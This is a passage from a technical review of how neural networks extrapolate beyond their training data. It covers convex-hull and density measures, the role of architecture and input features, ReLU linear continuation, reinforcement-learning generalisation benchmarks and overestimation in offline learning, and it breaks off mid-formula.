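In research on atoms and materials, which offers a broader test, the density of training data around an input predicts error better than whether the input is inside the training hull. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, studied models that predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them. They described each atom's surroundings with a long list of features and kept only the directions in which the data varied most. All test points were inside the training hull when they kept two directions, but almost none were when they kept 10 to 20, even for a flat cluster of 13 gold atoms that kept its structure throughout the simulation. In one benchmark, a fair number of test points stayed inside the hull, but these were exact copies of training points.

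The models were most accurate when they used enough directions to put most test points outside the hull, so a low-dimensional space does not always rescue the idea of interpolation. Zeni and colleagues then estimated the density of training data at each test point as

ρ = (k − 1) / (M · V),

where M is the number of training points and V is the volume that contains the k nearest ones. Average error rose as this density fell. The models were linear regressions on fixed features, so the pattern is not peculiar to neural networks.

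Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests that each left a group of materials out of training, such as every compound containing a particular element. Most of the tests were easy. On the Materials Project, a database of about 146,000 materials, the best network scored above 0.95 on 85% of the tests that left out one element, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The network's learned representations may explain why. In the magnesium test, 76% of the compounds fell in regions of the representation space that the training data covered well, although no training compound contained magnesium. In the oxygen test, 87% fell outside those regions, and the network scored close to 0 on them.

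Li and colleagues therefore distinguish data that are OOD only statistically from data that are also outside the training region in the network's representation. Extra training data reliably reduced the error on the first kind, but did little for the second and sometimes increased the error. When they enlarged a training set that contained no hydrogen from 10,000 materials to a million, the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. Density was an imperfect guide to the error on individual materials. They also estimated density from two-dimensional maps, which can distort the shape of the data. Balestriero and colleagues had warned about using such maps, but to judge hull membership rather than density.

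The hull can be useful when there are few dimensions. *Identification of high-reliability regions of machine learning predictions in materials science* (2023) built hulls from five features and found that, in all but one dataset, nearly all large errors fell outside them. Many predictions outside the hulls were also accurate, so being outside was a warning sign but didn't prove that a prediction was wrong.

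The choice of distance measure makes a large difference. In the white-dot example, any two different images are the same straight-line distance apart, whether the dot moves by one pixel or across the whole picture, so pixel distance would predict nothing. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) compared several measures for a biological model that predicts how gene activity changes after an intervention. The distance from a prediction to the nearest training response had a rank correlation with prediction quality of 0.81 when measured by direction alone, but 0.56 when measured in a straight line. Distances between the model's internal codes for the interventions were worse predictors in all 12 set-ups.

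*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) treats two inputs as similar if the network's output depends on its weights in a similar way for both. For a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on printed ones, greater similarity went with higher accuracy. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) uses the distance to the nearest training inputs in representation space, for a network trained on data from one hospital. The network was least accurate and least certain on the inputs furthest away. The paper notes that a small convolutional network is not very representative of the models behind the best-known scientific results, and the same caution applies to Bonnasse-Gahot's networks.

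No measure based on inputs alone can predict error perfectly, because the error also depends on the target function. An input may be far from the data in a direction that hardly affects the correct answer. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that networks can extrapolate stably in high dimensions if the target function is smooth enough and becomes smoother in its later coordinates.

### The hull in reinforcement learning

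Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, applied the idea of the hull to reinforcement learning from fixed datasets. They studied Q-functions, value functions that take an action as well as a state. In their toy task, an agent moves along a line, so a state and an action together form a point in a plane. The networks' errors tended to be low inside or near the hull of the recorded points and grew farther from it.

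Their theorem, however, depends on distance. It assumes an idealised, very wide network and compares its output at a new point x with its output at the nearest recorded point x′:

|Q(x) − Q(x′)| ≤ C(√(mδ) + 2δ),

where δ is the distance between the two points, m is the smaller of their distances from the origin, and C is a constant. Being inside the hull matters only because δ can then be no larger than the hull's diameter. That is a generous limit, since a point in a wide gap inside the hull can be much further from the data than a point just outside its edge. The theorem also limits only how much the network's output changes, and the true value may change by more. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, extend the region they treat as safe to include a margin around the hull, and pull the Q-values of unfamiliar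 actions there towards those of nearby recorded actions.

Hull membership is more informative in two dimensions than in many. The states and actions of a simulated robot can easily have 20 or more coordinates between them, and a million recorded steps would then fall short of the thresholds for both the ball and the cube. But experimenters usually vary only a few environment parameters. If they vary gravity and friction, the hull of a few dozen training contexts can cover most of the parameter range, and it is useful to check whether a test context lies inside it. For the robot's states, distance to the training states is likely to be more informative than hull membership.

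## The view that architecture decides what happens beyond the data

On a third view, a network's outputs beyond the training data depend on choices that people make before training, mainly the form of the inputs and the operations the network can perform. Infinitely many functions fit the training data equally well, so the data alone can't explain why the network gives one output and not another. Distance from the data can't explain this either, though it helps to predict how large the error will be. If this view is right, a network should extrapolate well when those choices match the problem and badly when they don't.

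### Why the data cannot choose

Between −π and π, the function sin x and the polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880 differ by less than 0.01. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, use this pair to show that a function's continuation is not identifiable from one training range, because agreement inside the range, however close, does not determine the function's values outside it.

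Noise makes the problem worse. Suppose two candidate functions typically differ by ε on the training range, and there are n measurements with noise of standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test on those measurements can guarantee a better chance of picking the true function than

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and 100 measurements, the limit is 60%, little better than a coin toss. With 10,000 measurements it rises to 99%, but other pairs of functions agree even more closely on the range and still diverge outside it.

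Without noise, enough data can in principle separate the sine from the polynomial, but cross-validation, the usual way of choosing between models, still often fails. It tests each model on held-out parts of the training range. In 300 trials, Aguilar and colleagues used it to choose among four sets of input features for a sine, and it chose the right set 81% of the time and a polynomial otherwise. Scoring the models on points just beyond the training range gave the right choice every time, but this requires some data from outside that range.

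A well-known theorem holds that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, and people sometimes cite it as the reason networks generalise. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that a histogram with narrow enough bars can also match any smooth curve, but gives no prediction for a bar that contains no data. Networks must therefore have some further inductive bias. The paper cites a proof that, among the possible weight settings of a wide network, a disproportionate share compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. This is a preference for functions that are simple for a network to compute, which are not always the ones with short formulas. The sine, for example, has a very short formula, but no finite ReLU network computes it exactly over an interval.

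### Features that remove the need to extrapolate

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on sin x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. With x as the input, the average error, as a percentage of the function's average size, was 0.3% inside the training range and 156% outside it. They then trained an identical network with sin x and cos x as inputs, and its error was 0.3% both inside and outside the range.

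The two new inputs, sin x and cos x, are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The point goes around the circle once as x goes from −π to π, and again as x goes from π to 3π. For example, x = π/2 and x = 5π/2 both give a sine of 1 and a cosine of 0. Every test point is therefore next to training points in the new coordinates, so extrapolation in x becomes interpolation in feature space.

This case is easy because one of the inputs is already the answer. The features also make the network predict a repeating function, whether or not that is correct. If the polynomial were the true function, the same predictions would be wrong by almost 100%. Earlier training can have the same effect. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the series as a sine wave even when its input came from the polynomial.

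Planetary orbits are a harder test. Kepler's third law says that a planet's orbital period T depends on its distance a from its star and the star's mass M as

log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M + constant.

Taking logarithms turns a curved relationship into a linear one. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 known planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars, and tested them on 481 planets further out.

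| Inputs | Model | Error within the range | Error beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and mass | Multilayer perceptron | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Their logarithms | Multilayer perceptron | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Their logarithms | Linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |

The right features helped the network only slightly because, unlike linear regression, it was not constrained to follow a straight line past the last planet.

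Features that are partly right can be misleading. On an artificial periodic problem, sine and cosine features with a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.26 outside the training range, compared with 0.01 for the exact features and 0.55 for none. Inside the range, their error was slightly lower than that of the exact features. When the function depended on four interacting inputs, exact features for only some of them made extrapolation worse than no features.

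### How ReLU networks continue

Even with no special features, a network has a default behaviour beyond its data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that for ReLU networks the default is a straight line. Suppose the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction v, so that x = tv. As t grows,

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βh,

where β is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within any small amount ε of β once t is of order 1/ε.

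The proof assumes a two-layer network trained with squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and training takes infinitely small steps, so mathematicians can calculate the final function exactly. Any finite ReLU network is linear past its last bend, and the theorem establishes how soon the network becomes linear. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, Xu and colleagues found that outputs became almost perfectly linear as soon as inputs left the training range.

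A straight line is a poor continuation of most functions. Suppose a network has learned x² between −3 and 3 and then continues along the tangent at x = 3, which is the line 6x − 9. Its error is

x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)²,

so the error grows with the square of the distance beyond the edge of the data.

| x | True value | Straight-line prediction | Error | Share of true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
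| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 6% |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 9 | 25% |
| 12 | 144 | 63 | 81 | 56% |
| 30 | 900 | 171 | 729 | 81% |

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses the same parabola to compare activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside a network. A network of sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, behaved much like ReLU. At x = 200, where the true value is 40,000, the GELU network returned about 1,100. Increasing the number of training points inside the range from 5 to 150 cut a small ReLU network's error there by a factor of eight, mostly by moving the bends to better places, but the function past the last bend was still a straight line.

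A network can extrapolate better when its activation function resembles the target function. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network with a quadratic activation extrapolated a quadratic function well, but a four-layer one did not, because each added layer raises the degree of the polynomial the network computes.

If the target is linear, the network's default of extrapolating linearly is right, but Xu and colleagues show that the training data must also cover every direction from the origin. Under the same idealisation, a two-layer ReLU network then converges to the correct linear function everywhere as the number of examples grows. A cube of training points around the origin is enough. The condition fails if one input was always positive in training. Linear regression would still extrapolate correctly to negative values, since it has one slope per input, but a ReLU network can bend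 at zero and take a different slope on the other side. In the experiments, errors were much larger when the training data left out some directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason accidental correlations do harm. If camels appear only in deserts, for example, the data leave out the direction that leads to a camel on grass.

In the first theorem, "far away" means far from the origin, not far from the data. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) studies the reverse case, where all the training data lie very far from the origin and the test point is close to it. The idealised network then follows a quadratic curve instead of a line. Where an engineer sets a sensor's zero point can therefore affect how a network extrapolates.

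### Drift towards a constant guess

Xu's theorem suggests that outputs should often run off to large values on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something quite different for images and text. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs moved towards a single constant, and it was usually close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input at all:

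f* = the value of f that minimises the average of L(f, yᵢ) over the training labels yᵢ,

where L is the loss that training minimises. For squared error, this is the average label. For ordinary classification, it is the share of each class in the training data, so the network becomes less confident.

The experiments used eight datasets and several kinds of change between training and testing.

| Dataset | What the network predicts | What changes at test time |
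|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Object class | Noise and other image corruptions |
| ImageNet | Object class | Artistic renditions; sketches |
| OfficeHome | Object class | Product images replaced by photographs, clip art or paintings |
| BREEDS living-17 | Class of living thing | New subtypes of the same classes |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | Class of object | New subtypes of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Class of review | Different reviewers |
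| SkinLesionPixels | A continuous value | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace | A person's age | Blur |

Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs came to the constant. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others because the test set contained only misclassified reviews, on which a network is likely to be less confident anyway.

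After training, a layer's weight matrix W responds strongly only to the few directions that the training examples use. The features φ of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so Wφ is smaller than usual, and the signal shrinks further with each layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases (the fixed vectors b that the layers add), which don't depend on the input. Kang and colleagues calculated what the later layers output when the signal is zero and found that it closely matched the best constant guess. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* similarly predicts failure when test inputs need feature directions that the training data doesn't cover.

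Two exceptions fit this explanation, because a very unfamiliar input can still strongly activate the features a network relies on. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause mistakes, produced larger signals than normal images and pushed the outputs away from the constant. The age-prediction network behaved the same way when Kang and colleagues added scattered noise to the faces, and predicted higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

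Engineers can use the drift to make a system more cautious. In one test, the system earned +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward of each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, a constant guess for any label is worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

while declining is worth 0. As the images became noisier, the predictions drifted towards these values and the system declined more often. A standard classifier, trained to name the right class, almost never declined, because declining was never the correct answer in its training data. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor did increasingly better as the images became less familiar.

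### Growing inputs and unfamiliar patterns

Linear growth and drift towards a constant can both occur in the same network. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(x₁) + 0.5,

and suppose all its training inputs were close to (1, 0). If the input grows to (10, 0), the output grows to 30.5. If the input is instead (0, 1), which is no larger than the training inputs but points in a direction the weights ignore, the output is just the bias, 0.5. It stays at 0.5 for (0, 10) as well. This is consistent with Xu's theorem, since a constant is a straight line with a slope of zero.

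Xu and colleagues let the input grow without limit in one direction. Kang and colleagues studied images, where pixel values are bounded and unfamiliar inputs differ in pattern rather than being much larger. Their theoretical analysis also assumes inputs of limited size. Rocha and colleagues offer a different explanation, that many networks can't diverge because they have bounded outputs or normalisation layers that keep signals at a standard size. This is true of many classifiers, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw the same shrinking signals in networks without normalisation layers and the same drift in networks that predict unbounded quantities.

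A robot joint moving at twice the highest speed in training gives the policy network a larger input than it has seen, while an unfamiliar room mostly changes the pattern in a camera image. The network might overreact to the larger input and fall back on an average action for the unfamiliar image, which isn't necessarily safe. If half the demonstrations steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the constant action that minimises squared error steers straight into it. Kang and colleagues tested only single decisions and left multi-step problems to later work.

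### Building an algorithm into the network

Some neural networks extrapolate very well on problems that are far from linear. The clearest example is finding the shortest route between points in a road network. A graph neural network represents each junction, or node, by a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the lists of neighbouring nodes. A small multilayer perceptron processes the information from each neighbour, and a fixed operation, usually a sum, combines the results.

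The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, works in a similar way. It updates the distance d from the starting point to each node u by

d(u) ← min over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v, u)],

where w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. If one neighbour is 3 km from the start and 4 km from u, and another is 5 km from the start and 1 km from u, then the new distance is min(7, 6) = 6 km.

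If a graph neural network trained to find shortest paths sums the information from neighbouring nodes, its perceptron has to learn to take the minimum from examples. It can do this within the training range, but the minimum isn't linear, so nothing ensures that the perceptron will compute it correctly beyond that range. If the network takes the minimum itself, the perceptron only has to learn to add two numbers. Addition is linear, and a ReLU network can extrapolate it to roads far longer than any in training. Xu and colleagues propose more generally that a network extrapolates when its designers build in the nonlinear steps and leave only nearly linear ones to be learned.

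Xu and colleagues tested the idea on three problems. On shortest paths, networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated better to larger graphs, new graph structures and new edge lengths than networks with a built-in sum. A built-in maximum similarly helped networks find the largest number of connections at any node. For the third problem, predicting how objects move under gravity, they kept the architecture and changed the inputs. They computed the inverse-square pull between each pair of objects in advance, which added no information but left a linear sum for the network to learn, and extrapolation to new masses and distances improved. These changes made little difference within the training range, so ordinary test scores would not have shown which design extrapolated better.

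The training graphs still had to be varied. When the task was to find the largest number of connections at any node, networks trained on rings, where every node has two, did worse than networks trained on more irregular graphs.

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, turned the principle into a guarantee. In their simplest case, the network has five parameters and trains on eight graphs with one or two edges each. If its error on every node is below ε/20, it performs one Bellman–Ford step on any graph with an error of at most ε times the correct value, plus ε. Eight graphs are enough because they determine every straight piece of the function that matters.

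For larger networks, Nerem and colleagues add a penalty for each nonzero weight. Bellman–Ford is the solution that needs the fewest nonzero weights, so the penalty rules out solutions that fit the small graphs in some other way. The theorem applies to networks that come close to the lowest possible loss. It doesn't prove that training will get there, though in practice gradient descent with a related penalty did. The guarantee also covers only a fixed number of steps, K, so on a large graph the network gives correct shortest distances only where the shortest path has at most K edges.

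### Memory and longer sequences

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, asked whether architecture also determines which rules a network can carry over to longer inputs. They trained 20,910 models on short sequences from 15 tasks and tested them on longer ones. They sorted the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the kind of memory a simple machine needs to solve them. A fixed amount of memory is enough to keep a running total that wraps around after reaching a set number. Reversing a string of any length requires a stack, where the machine adds and removes items at the top. Binary addition is in a higher class, which requires a tape on which the machine can reach every entry.

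Plain recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalise on tasks that needed more than a fixed amount of memory. LSTMs, recurrent networks with a more elaborate internal state, could also handle tasks that require counting. Only networks with an added stack or tape generalised on the harder tasks. Some of the failing networks fitted their training data perfectly, and more data or longer training didn't help. Each score is the best of ten runs from different starting weights, so bad luck is unlikely to explain a complete failure.

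The study is strong evidence against the idea that a network with enough capacity and data will find the right rule. It is less informative about current language models, because Delétang and colleagues required transformers to produce the whole answer in a single pass. A language model that writes out intermediate steps can use its own text as memory, and least-to-most prompting solved SCAN's length test in roughly this way.

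Later experiments by Aguilar and colleagues suggest that architecture can matter less than how the network represents position. They trained transformers and two newer sequence architectures, Mamba and S4D, to label each place in a sequence according to a random pattern that repeated after a fixed number of steps. The networks trained on four repetitions and were tested on the next two. With the sine-based position code that is standard for transformers, all three were wrong 98–99% of the time, about as often as random guessing. With a code that repeated at the same rate as the pattern, the average error was at most 0.2% for all three. When the networks had to learn the rate themselves, training didn't reliably find it, even though they could represent the correct code.

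### Does extrapolation require an exact match?

Rocha and colleagues propose, based on results like these, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if the computation behind its prediction has the same structure as the process that generated the data. The two must agree on every valid input by construction, not just where training fitted the model to the data. A program that multiplies x by itself meets this criterion for x², but a ReLU network that approximates x² does not, however small its error on the training range. A ReLU network can meet it for |x|, which consists of two straight pieces, and such a network extrapolates |x| almost perfectly if the bend lies inside the training range.

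The criterion applies to each step between input and prediction. Rocha and colleagues built a network to predict 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. A built-in step computes r exactly, and the network learns only how the output depends on r. The built-in step extrapolated to angles absent from training, where the network's error was 0.046, about the same as on familiar inputs. The learned step didn't extrapolate to new distances, where the error was 4.88, twice that of an ordinary network.

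Another experiment used the function sin(x² + y²), with training points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and test points between 2.2 and 4. The function repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π, so anyone who knows this can work out the values at 56.3% of the test points from values in the training range. A search over mathematical formulas recovered the function and was correct on those points to within rounding error. An ensemble of networks had an average error above 4, although the function stays between −1 and 1. The points that could be worked out from the training range were, on average, further from the training data than the rest. A point's distance from the training data may indicate that a fitted network will fail there, but it doesn't show whether the data determine the answer.

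The formula search also needed the sine in its list of allowed operations, and returned a wrong formula without it. Rocha and colleagues argue that this is typical, and that a person supplied the structure in nearly every success, whether it was a minimum, a logarithm or a repeating position code. They conclude that larger networks alone won't extrapolate in this way. TimesFM is a partial counterexample, since its bias toward repeating patterns came from pretraining and nobody built it in for this problem. However, that bias gave only approximate results, with an error of 9%, and it was wrong when the data came from the polynomial.

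The criterion's main weakness is that it treats useful approximations as failures. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (Wei, Zampetakis and Sous, 2026) compares polynomials, Gaussian processes (a statistical method that predicts from similarity to the training points) and neural networks. It trains the models on one side of a sharp physical change, such as a magnet losing its magnetisation at a certain temperature, and tests them on the other.

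| System | Polynomial | Gaussian process | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 7.8% | 5.5% | 28.8% |
| Superconductor | 11.9% | 5.4% | 23.1% |
| Electron in a vibrating crystal | 3.5% | 2.3% | 39.5% |
| Mixture of two liquids | 2.4% | 0.0% | 36.5% |
| Fluid heated from below | 11.2% | 13.5% | 9.8% |

The figures are average errors relative to how much the true values vary. A polynomial can represent the true function exactly only for the magnet. On the other four systems the polynomials were approximations, but they extrapolated well enough to locate the change to within about 5% wherever Wei and colleagues could check. The neural network did best on the heated fluid because its output happened to level off, and the true temperature profile there also stops depending on the strength of the heating.

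Rocha and colleagues would accept their claim as refuted only by exact agreement that doesn't get worse on test inputs chosen to be difficult. These results don't meet that standard. Wei and colleagues found that the error outside the training range, relative to the error inside it, generally grew as a power of the distance. But the standard set by Rocha and colleagues makes their claim close to true by definition, since only an exact model can be exact everywhere. If generalising means being accurate enough at some useful distance from the data, the standard is too strict. Even the straight-line continuation of x² is only 6% off at x = 4.

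Results from medical imaging are similar. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to detect tumours in tissue samples from three hospitals and tested it on samples from a fourth, which stained them differently. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network's score rose from 0.75 to 0.98 when they corrected the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light. Standardising each image's colours without such a model gave 0.99. The network did not contain an exact account of what makes tissue cancerous in either case.

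The best argument for exactness concerns chains of predictions. Suppose each of 20 steps adds an error of 0.0001 and can double any error it receives. By the bound that Rocha and colleagues derive, the final error can reach

0.0001 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹) ≈ 105,

whereas a chain of exact steps has no error to amplify. If each step instead halves the errors it receives, as a stable feedback controller might, the total never exceeds 0.0002. How much exactness matters to an agent therefore depends partly on whether its environment and its own corrections amplify small mistakes or reduce them.

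## What happens when agents leave their training range

Researchers measure how badly small mistakes hurt an agent by training it under one set of physical conditions and running it under another. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) reported the first systematic measurements of this kind. Ordinary agents performed fairly well under new conditions inside their training range and much worse outside it. Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly show the same pattern, though how much performance drops depends heavily on what changes.

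### The Packer benchmark

Packer and colleagues used six simulated control tasks and varied two or three physical parameters in each, such as the length of a pole or the friction of the ground. Every task had three versions. The fixed version kept the parameters at their default values. The random version drew each parameter from a range around the default at the start of every episode, and the extreme version drew each from two outer ranges, one on either side of the random range. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the default motor power was 0.75, the random range was 0.6 to 0.9, and the extreme ranges were 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.9 to 1.1. Every parameter in an extreme environment was therefore outside its random range.

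They trained agents on each version for 15,000 episodes, tested them on all three, and recorded the percentage of episodes in which the agent succeeded. The interpolation score is the success rate of agents that both trained and were tested on the random version, so "between" refers here to environment parameters. The extrapolation score combines three success rates:

extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3).

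The first letter gives the training version and the second the test version, with D for fixed ("deterministic"), R for random and E for extreme. Low values pull this geometric mean down more than they would an ordinary average. For example, success rates of 90%, 50% and 10% average 50% but have a geometric mean of 36%, and a single zero makes the score zero.

Only RE trains an agent on a range of conditions and then tests it outside that range. In DR and DE, the agent trains under a single setting, so any change takes it outside its training conditions. The published tables don't list RE separately, so readers can't tell how much of a low score comes from leaving a training range and how much from training on a single setting.

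The most widely used algorithm in the study was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can change the policy. With a plain feed-forward network, PPO averaged 78% on the fixed environment, 71% on interpolation and 48% on extrapolation.

| Task | Success means | Fixed | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balancing a pole for 195 steps | 100% | 100% | 86% |
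| MountainCar | Reaching a hilltop within 110 steps | 100% | 84% | 90% |
| Acrobot | Swinging a jointed arm up within 80 steps | 87% | 73% | 65% |
| Pendulum | Keeping a pendulum near vertical | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| HalfCheetah | Walking 20 metres on two legs | 97% | 95% | 39% |
| Hopper | Hopping 20 metres on one leg | 86% | 40% | 10% |

PPO never learned the fixed version of Pendulum. Without that task, the three averages would rise to 94%, 78% and 58%. HalfCheetah most clearly shows performance dropping at the edge of the training range, since PPO did almost as well on the random version as on the fixed one. On Hopper, success had already fallen by more than half inside the range.

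Packer and colleagues also tested A2C, another standard algorithm, and two methods meant to improve generalisation. Both methods are built on a standard algorithm. EPOpt trains mainly on the tenth of episodes with the lowest reward, to make the agent robust. RL² uses a recurrent network that receives past actions and rewards, to help the agent adapt.

| Method | Fixed | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
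|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | 22% | 30% | 21% |

Plain A2C extrapolated best on average. EPOpt improved PPO, doubling its Hopper scores to 81% for interpolation and 21% for extrapolation, but mostly failed to learn when combined with A2C. RL² extrapolated well only on Pendulum, where it reached 82% with A2C.

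The RL² scores are weak evidence about adaptation in general, because the method often failed even in the fixed environment. PPO with a similar recurrent network and no adaptive method reached only 27% there, so many of the failures probably came from the difficulty of training recurrent networks. Giving RL² more experience of each environment did not help on average. With A2C, its extrapolation score was 56% with one episode per environment, 34% with two and 28% with five.

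### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment much like this benchmark. The agents trained on recorded data from simulated robots whose mass and damping were 0.5 or 1.5 times their usual values. The tests used the usual values (interpolation) and twice the usual values (extrapolation). When interpolating, an agent without memory matched an oracle policy, which had data from the test conditions, in two of three environments, but it fell short of the oracle in all three when extrapolating.

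Methods designed for new contexts still don't reliably beat ordinary ones far from the training data. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) compared two such methods with an ordinary baseline. On a pendulum task, all three performed similarly until the mass exceeded about 1.6, and beyond that the baseline did best. The baseline also did best on a cart task when gravity changed by much more than in training, but one of the other two methods did better when the pole length changed.

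Some test designs have become stricter. Packer's extreme ranges begin where the random ones end, so a test environment can be almost identical to a training one. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on masses or frictions from 0.66 to 1.52 times normal, then tests on values from 0.44 to 0.53 and from 1.95 to 2.25 times normal, leaving a gap on each side of the training range.

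The largest recent tests are of robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. These models are related to Packer's reinforcement learning agents but learn mostly from demonstrations. The usual test is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters those tasks in seven ways, including changes to the lighting, camera position and arm's starting position. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports 97.2% success on LIBERO and 79.5% on the altered tasks, which its model was not trained on. Tests of two policies from October 2026 show which changes lower the success rate.

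| Change to the task | *RoboSeed* (2026) | *E0.5* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| Camera position | 65.7% | 84.4% |
| Starting position of the arm | 60.8% | 83.7% |
| All seven kinds | 80.0% | 88.8% |

The policy in the first column succeeded on 96.8% of the standard tasks, so new lighting barely lowered its success rate. *RoboSeed* warns that the kinds of change differ in difficulty, and these tests don't separate interpolation from extrapolation as Packer's do. Still, the difference between the columns suggests that better models can recover much of the lost performance.

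*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested nine models, changing only the robot's hardware and set-up. Training on visual disturbances did not protect the models against faults that leave the camera image unchanged, such as an arm that responds more weakly to commands.

How well language models perform after reinforcement learning can also depend on distance from the training data, measured here in a learned latent space. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) grouped test questions by how close they were in meaning to the training set. Training improved performance on the closest group and worsened it on the most distant. Because the training set was deliberately narrow, this result shows a risk of specialised training and may not apply to reinforcement learning in general.

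### How errors compound

A small rise in a classifier's error rate costs about as much accuracy as one would expect. For an agent the cost can be far larger. Suppose a walking robot has to get through 1,000 steps, and at each one it has a small, independent chance p of falling and being unable to get up. It finishes with probability

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

A robot that must complete 1,000 steps without an error finishes about 90% of its runs if the chance of an error at each step is 1 in 10,000. If unfamiliar ground raises that chance to 1 in 1,000, it finishes only about 37%. The same change in a classifier's error rate would lower its accuracy from 99.99% to 99.9%.

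Most mistakes aren't fatal, but they can compound. In the worst case that Ross and colleagues analysed, the agent never gets back to familiar states. How often an agent recovers therefore matters as much as how often it slips. Suppose it moves from familiar to unfamiliar states with probability s per step and returns with probability r. In the long run, it spends

s / (s + r)

of its time in unfamiliar states. With s = 1% and r = 50%, that share is 2%. If a change in gravity raises s to 5% and cuts r to 5%, the share is 50%. A new context can easily do both, because familiar actions have different effects and the agent has had no practice at correcting the results.

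Packer and colleagues saw signs of learned recovery in HalfCheetah. Agents trained on the random and extreme versions developed a forward-leaning gait and could start moving again after falling on their faces. In the more extreme settings, they also took shorter, stiffer strides, which made them slower but harder to knock over. The robot arm results are consistent with this. A displaced arm starts in an unusual position, and *LIBERO-Plus* found that this threw off both its path and its final position. A change in lighting, by contrast, alters the image but not the required movements.

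### Overestimated values in offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded experience. The agent estimates the value of every action it might take, including actions missing from the data, and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is usually an overestimate.

Suppose that in some state, one recorded action is worth 1.0 and the network estimates it accurately. Ten other actions never appear in the data. Each is truly worth 0.5, and the network's estimate of each is 0.5 plus an independent random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54, so the highest of the ten estimates averages

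0.5 + 1.54 ≈ 2.0.

The best action is the known one, worth 1.0, but the agent chooses it only if its estimates for all ten untried actions fall below 1.0, which happens about 2.5% of the time. Otherwise, it picks an untried action and gets 0.5. With a hundred untried actions, the highest estimate would average about 3.0. Real networks tend to make similar errors on similar actions, which reduces this overestimation. If all ten estimates shared the same error, the highest would average 0.5, with no bias.

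A classifier also picks its highest score, but its mistake ends with that one answer. Value estimates learn from each other, so one inflated estimate raises others. Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, give the usual training target for the value of taking action a in state s:

r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

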